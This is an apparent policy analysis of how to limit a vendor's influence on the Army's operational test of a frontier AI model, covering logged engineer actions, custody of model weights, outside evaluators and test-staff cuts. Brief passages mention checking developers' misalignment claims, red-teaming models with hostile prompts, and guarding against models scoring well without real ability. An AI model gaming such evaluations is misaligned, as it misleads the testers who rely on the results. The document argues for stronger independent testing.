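The measures in the table might limit the vendor's influence on a result, whereas a record of who operated the model in each session would only show how far that influence went. The measures differ in how well they address the three premises of the employee ban, which are that the contractor gains from a good result, that its experts get more out of a system than troops can, and that the test should predict performance in combat. Measures marked "Constructed" extend an existing rule and do not come from a published proposal, though others may have suggested something similar.

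| Measure | Origin | Premises it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Binding plan for the vendor's combat role | Constructed from the combat-role exception | Expertise and prediction |
| Vendor staff who act only on logged instructions | Constructed | Contractor's interest |
| Government custody of the weights | Extends the Pentagon's AI testing manual, which recommends access to weights | All three, if troops will use the same copy |
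| Outside evaluators with deep access | Apollo Research | Contractor's interest |
| New waiver of the employee ban | Constructed from section 4171(e)(2) | Contractor's interest |
| Vendor data with independent validation | Congress, in section 218 | Contractor's interest, in part |
| No fielding without an independent test | Constructed from the production rule in section 4171(a) | All three |

### A binding plan for the vendor's role

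Before the test, the Army could write down exactly what the vendor's staff will do for the brigade in combat, and hold them to it. It can do much of this now, because the combat-role exception already depends on a plan. Making the plan binding after the test as well would be new. If the brigade had an engineer beside its staff officers during the test, the wartime contract would have to provide one, and a later decision to remove the engineer would trigger a follow-on test.

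The result would then predict how the system will perform for troops, with any expert help they will have. The plan would not address the vendor's interest in a good score, since the engineer would still work for the vendor.

A program office might plan for generous contractor support to get a good test score, knowing that nobody would pay for that support later. Requiring a funded contract before the test would make this expensive. If the plan put one engineer in each of 30 brigades, at $400,000 a year each, the office would have to commit $12 million a year. The contract could still expire before a war began, so the follow-on test would remain important.

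### Engineers who act only on instructions

If the testers want to switch off a filter for 50 planning problems and only the vendor can do it, a vendor engineer could make the change on a written instruction from the Army's test command. Software would log everything the engineer did.

The employee ban has no exception for supervised work, so it would forbid a contractor's engineer from helping under instruction unless the engineer had a planned combat role. To allow it, Congress would have to amend the statute for major weapon programs, and the Pentagon would have to relax its own rule for the rest. The instructions would also have to be specific, such as an order to load version 4, because an engineer told only to improve the answers would have to use judgement, which brings in the expertise that the test is supposed to exclude.

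The testers may not know enough to tell whether a command does what the engineer says it does, but they could check a sample afterwards on a separate copy of the system. Suppose the log contains 2,000 actions, and 20 of them did not do what the engineer said. A random check of 100 actions has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a check of 300 has a 96% chance. The log should go straight to an Army computer, because the vendor could edit a log kept on its own servers. Even a complete log would not show a fault that the engineer noticed and chose not to mention.

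### Government custody of the weights

If the Army had its own copy of the weights, it could run the test without the vendor's staff and without sending them the questions. It would need the vendor's consent, chips and staff to run the model, and protection against theft of the weights. It would also need the filters, standing instructions and tools that the brigade uses with the model.

Vendors have good reason to refuse to hand over a copy of a model, since each extra copy is another target for thieves. But Anthropic let partner companies run Claude Gov on platforms where it could not read the prompts, so a leading vendor has already accepted something close to outside custody. Others might agree to lend a copy for the length of a test. Section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 defense act creates a Pentagon task force to develop AI "sandboxes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber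 and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These isolated, controlled computing environments might suit such a loan.

Testing a borrowed copy of the model would not reveal the queues and outages of a hosted service, so a brigade that will rely on the vendor's servers in combat would still need a field exercise using those servers.

Some tests may not require access to a model's weights. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes a testbed for AI agents that would rely only on queries and outputs. The Army could use such a testbed with vendors that never release their weights, but a vendor that hosts the model could still read the test questions.

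### Outside evaluators

Apollo Research argues that outsiders need deep, lasting access to check a developer's claims about misalignment, and Anthropic has given METR employee-like access. The Army could require similar access for evaluators it chooses. They would need the model's raw reasoning, its past transcripts and a variant without safeguards to search for hazards the brigade's exercise would miss.

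It would matter who paid the evaluators, because both bans might cover evaluators hired by the vendor. Even evaluators with no ties to the vendor could not show how well ordinary officers would use the model.

Relying on a vendor for access can make evaluators less independent, because a vendor that can withdraw access can punish a harsh report. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its risk report, but did not do so. The Army could have evaluators report to the test director and write their access into the purchase contract, so that the vendor would breach the contract by shutting them out. That would protect them during the Army's test, but they might still want the same vendor's cooperation on other work.

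### A new waiver

Congress could let the test director lift the employee ban for particular tasks, such as diagnosing a crash that has stopped the test. This waiver could follow the existing one for advisers, which requires a written finding of impartiality and a review by the Inspector General.

Copying that wording would leave a gap, because even impartial engineers who work on the system during the test could raise the brigade's score from 40% to 70%, as in the earlier example. The new waiver would need a second finding, either that the work will not raise the score above what troops can expect or that the testers will report separate results with and without that work.

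Waivers could become routine, especially when a program is late and only the vendor can fix the model. But once the Pentagon has issued its guidance on section 218, the Secretary will be able to remove the whole test by designating a program for that pathway. A waiver for one task, with written reasons, would do less damage than removing the test. That is a reason to allow waivers only if program offices would use them instead of the pathway, and they might use both. Congress could limit the risk by making each waiver expire when the test ends and requiring the director to describe it in the test report.

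### Vendor data that others validate

Congress has already chosen this approach for programs on the section 218 pathway, but with independent validation only "if needed". Congress could make validation compulsory, which would reduce the effect of the vendor's interest, though data from the vendor's laboratory would still be weak evidence of how soldiers will perform.

Validators can check only what the vendor gives them, but a register of evaluations would help them find out what is missing. The vendor would tell the Army about each evaluation before starting it, and deliver the results whether they were good or bad. Suppose the vendor registers 50 evaluations of equal size and delivers results for 40, with an average success rate of 96%. The model's overall rate could then be anywhere from about 77%, if it failed every task in the missing ten, to about 97%, if it passed them all. The testers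 could report that range until the vendor delivered the rest.

A vendor could still run private trials first and register only evaluations it expected to go well. The testers would need new problems of their own to detect this.

### Refusing to field what cannot be tested

The present production rule delays only full production, not use in operations. A stricter version would bar the Pentagon from using a model in operations until someone independent of the vendor had tested it with typical users. This would preserve all three premises, because the Pentagon would go without the model rather than skip the test.

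Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, has defended the principle behind such a rule. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf calls independent assessment of companies' claims an "existing core requirement" of military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf was commenting on the Pentagon's frontier AI projects and did not propose this rule.

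Waiting can also lead to deaths, because a brigade with an imperfectly tested model may fight better than one with no model. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth accepted that trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," as Scanlon reported. One answer is to apply the rule only where a bad response could get people killed, as in targeting, and to exempt uses such as letter-writing. The rule could also copy the Pentagon's procedure for urgent needs, which allows part of the evaluation to take place after deployment.

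A credible threat to refuse a model might also persuade vendors to allow more access. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks, so a vendor that blocked testing could lose work to a competitor. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon showed that it will give up a leading model over contract terms. But if every vendor refused to allow the testing, the brigade would have no model to use.

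### What Congress and the Pentagon have started

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team to assess AI models across the department. The Congressional Research Service describes a framework that will include standards for models' performance, testing procedures and security requirements. *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the requirements will be mandatory and will cover models already in use and future ones.

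The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no limit on the vendor's part in these assessments. That could make the brigade's test less independent if the team asked vendors to help write its performance standards and the Army then used those standards in the test. The vendor could argue, as with a published benchmark, that it had written them for models in general. The Army would reduce this risk by setting its own pass mark.

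In March 2026 the Pentagon also began looking for a common testing tool. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes the program, MYSTIC DEPOT, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit runs with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The two agencies asked companies for software that could test any vendor's AI against "government-defined criteria", including on networks with no outside connection. The software should simulate failing networks, attack models with hostile prompts and make it hard for a model to score well without being good at the job.

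A comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together may be the most useful feature for the brigade. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) also describes this comparison. If the officers succeed on 40% of tasks with the model, they are better off using it when their success rate without it is 25%, but not when that rate is 45%.

The government would define the criteria, but it also asked industry for benchmarks and a method of developing scoring criteria. If a frontier vendor supplied these, it might help set the criteria for an operational test of its own model, which the statute forbids. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by choosing a company that sells no models. Even then, a simulated network could not replace the brigade's field exercise.

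### The fiscal 2027 proposals

A May draft of section 1512 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. It would aim to deploy AI systems within 30 days of their public release, which is already a Pentagon goal. The framework would cover shared platforms, such as a department-wide chat service, but not systems for a single mission, such as the brigade's.

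The draft calls for a registry of each system's version history, which would help testers identify which model they had tested. It also requires the framework to comply with all applicable testing rules. This provision would not restore an initial operational test that section 218 had removed, because the rule requiring that test would no longer apply.

Section 1513 of the draft would affect the brigade's model more directly. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including AI for operational planning. The policies would have to require operational testing in proportion to the mission's risk and set criteria for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its model. Neither section limits what a vendor's staff may do in a test.

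The rapid deployment framework is still a proposal, as no final act was public as of early December. According to MeriTalk, the framework was in the bill that the House committee approved in June. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). An attempt to bring the Senate's version to the floor had failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, because it needed 60. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version. Later amendments may have changed the May wording of the framework.

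### Who would do the checking

Nearly all of these measures need government staff who can read test plans, check samples of the logs and rerun tests. For the brigade, the Army's test command would do most of this work, and the test director's office, which has lost most of its civilian staff, would oversee it if the program was on that office's oversight list.

Hegseth's May 2025 order cut the operational test office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staff had filled 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which reported on GAO's June 2026 findings. Other counts are lower, with GAO's published breakdown by area adding up to 89 posts and a defence official telling DefenseScoop that 82 civilians worked there. The counts may treat staff on loan from the military departments differently.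 By any of them, the order cut the civilian workforce by more than 60%, before a partial recovery to 45 posts.

The oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts do not explain all of the drop. GAO found that some programs had finished testing and that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office also decided that some programs no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programs per authorised civilian post, up from two or three, depending on the count.

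The office also lost its contractor analysts, who came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. GAO found that when their work stopped, the office's access to the data was disrupted for about two months. Hegseth's order let the office request contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. If it does, the limit on advisers who have worked on the system will again affect whom it can hire.

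Lost expertise may be harder to replace. Scanlon reported that the reorganisation eliminated a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is not an obvious substitute, since it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

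Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams and red teams (groups that play the attacker) that support operational tests, unless the Secretary first sends Congress a certification. One of these teams could play the enemy in the brigade's exercise.

The log checks alone would need only a small staff. Suppose ten AI programs each update their models 13 times a year, and testers check 300 logged actions per update at ten minutes each. Each update would take 50 hours to check, for a total of 6,500 hours a year, or full-time work for about four people. The services' test agencies could share this work. But the testers would have to understand frontier models well enough to recognise a misleading log entry. People with that knowledge would also be useful to the vendors, which can probably pay them more.

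### The argument over the cuts

The Department of Defense justified the reorganization in its 2025 order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. The department said these functions were hampering the rapid delivery of weapons. The office was to perform its statutory duties with 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

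The argument has some merit because the director's staff analyse data that the services' test agencies have already evaluated. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon that had. It relied partly on interviews with staff who had to take on their former colleagues' work. But a second analysis is valuable because the first comes from the service that wants the weapon. The return to 45 posts also suggests that even the Pentagon found 30 too few. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending act, but the office had not submitted it as of May.

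Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act was Congress's response to the cuts. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the section as requiring the Secretary to ensure that the budget request for the director's office is "sufficient" for its statutory duties. The letter says the section also covers resources for contracts with research centres like the Institute for Defense Analyses. The quoted words set no minimum number of staff, so a Secretary who believes 30 civilians are enough could call a budget for 30 sufficient. Congress would also have to approve the money.

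Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent the letter to Hegseth on 12 August 2026. They argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting section 904's requirements, although GAO had made no formal recommendations. They urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the annual reports, all of which had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July.

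The letter contains 26 questions, with answers due by 26 August. One is whether defence industry representatives helped decide which programs to drop from the oversight list. It includes no evidence that they did. If they did, companies could have influenced whether the director would examine their systems, and neither the employee ban nor the criteria ban would have prevented it.
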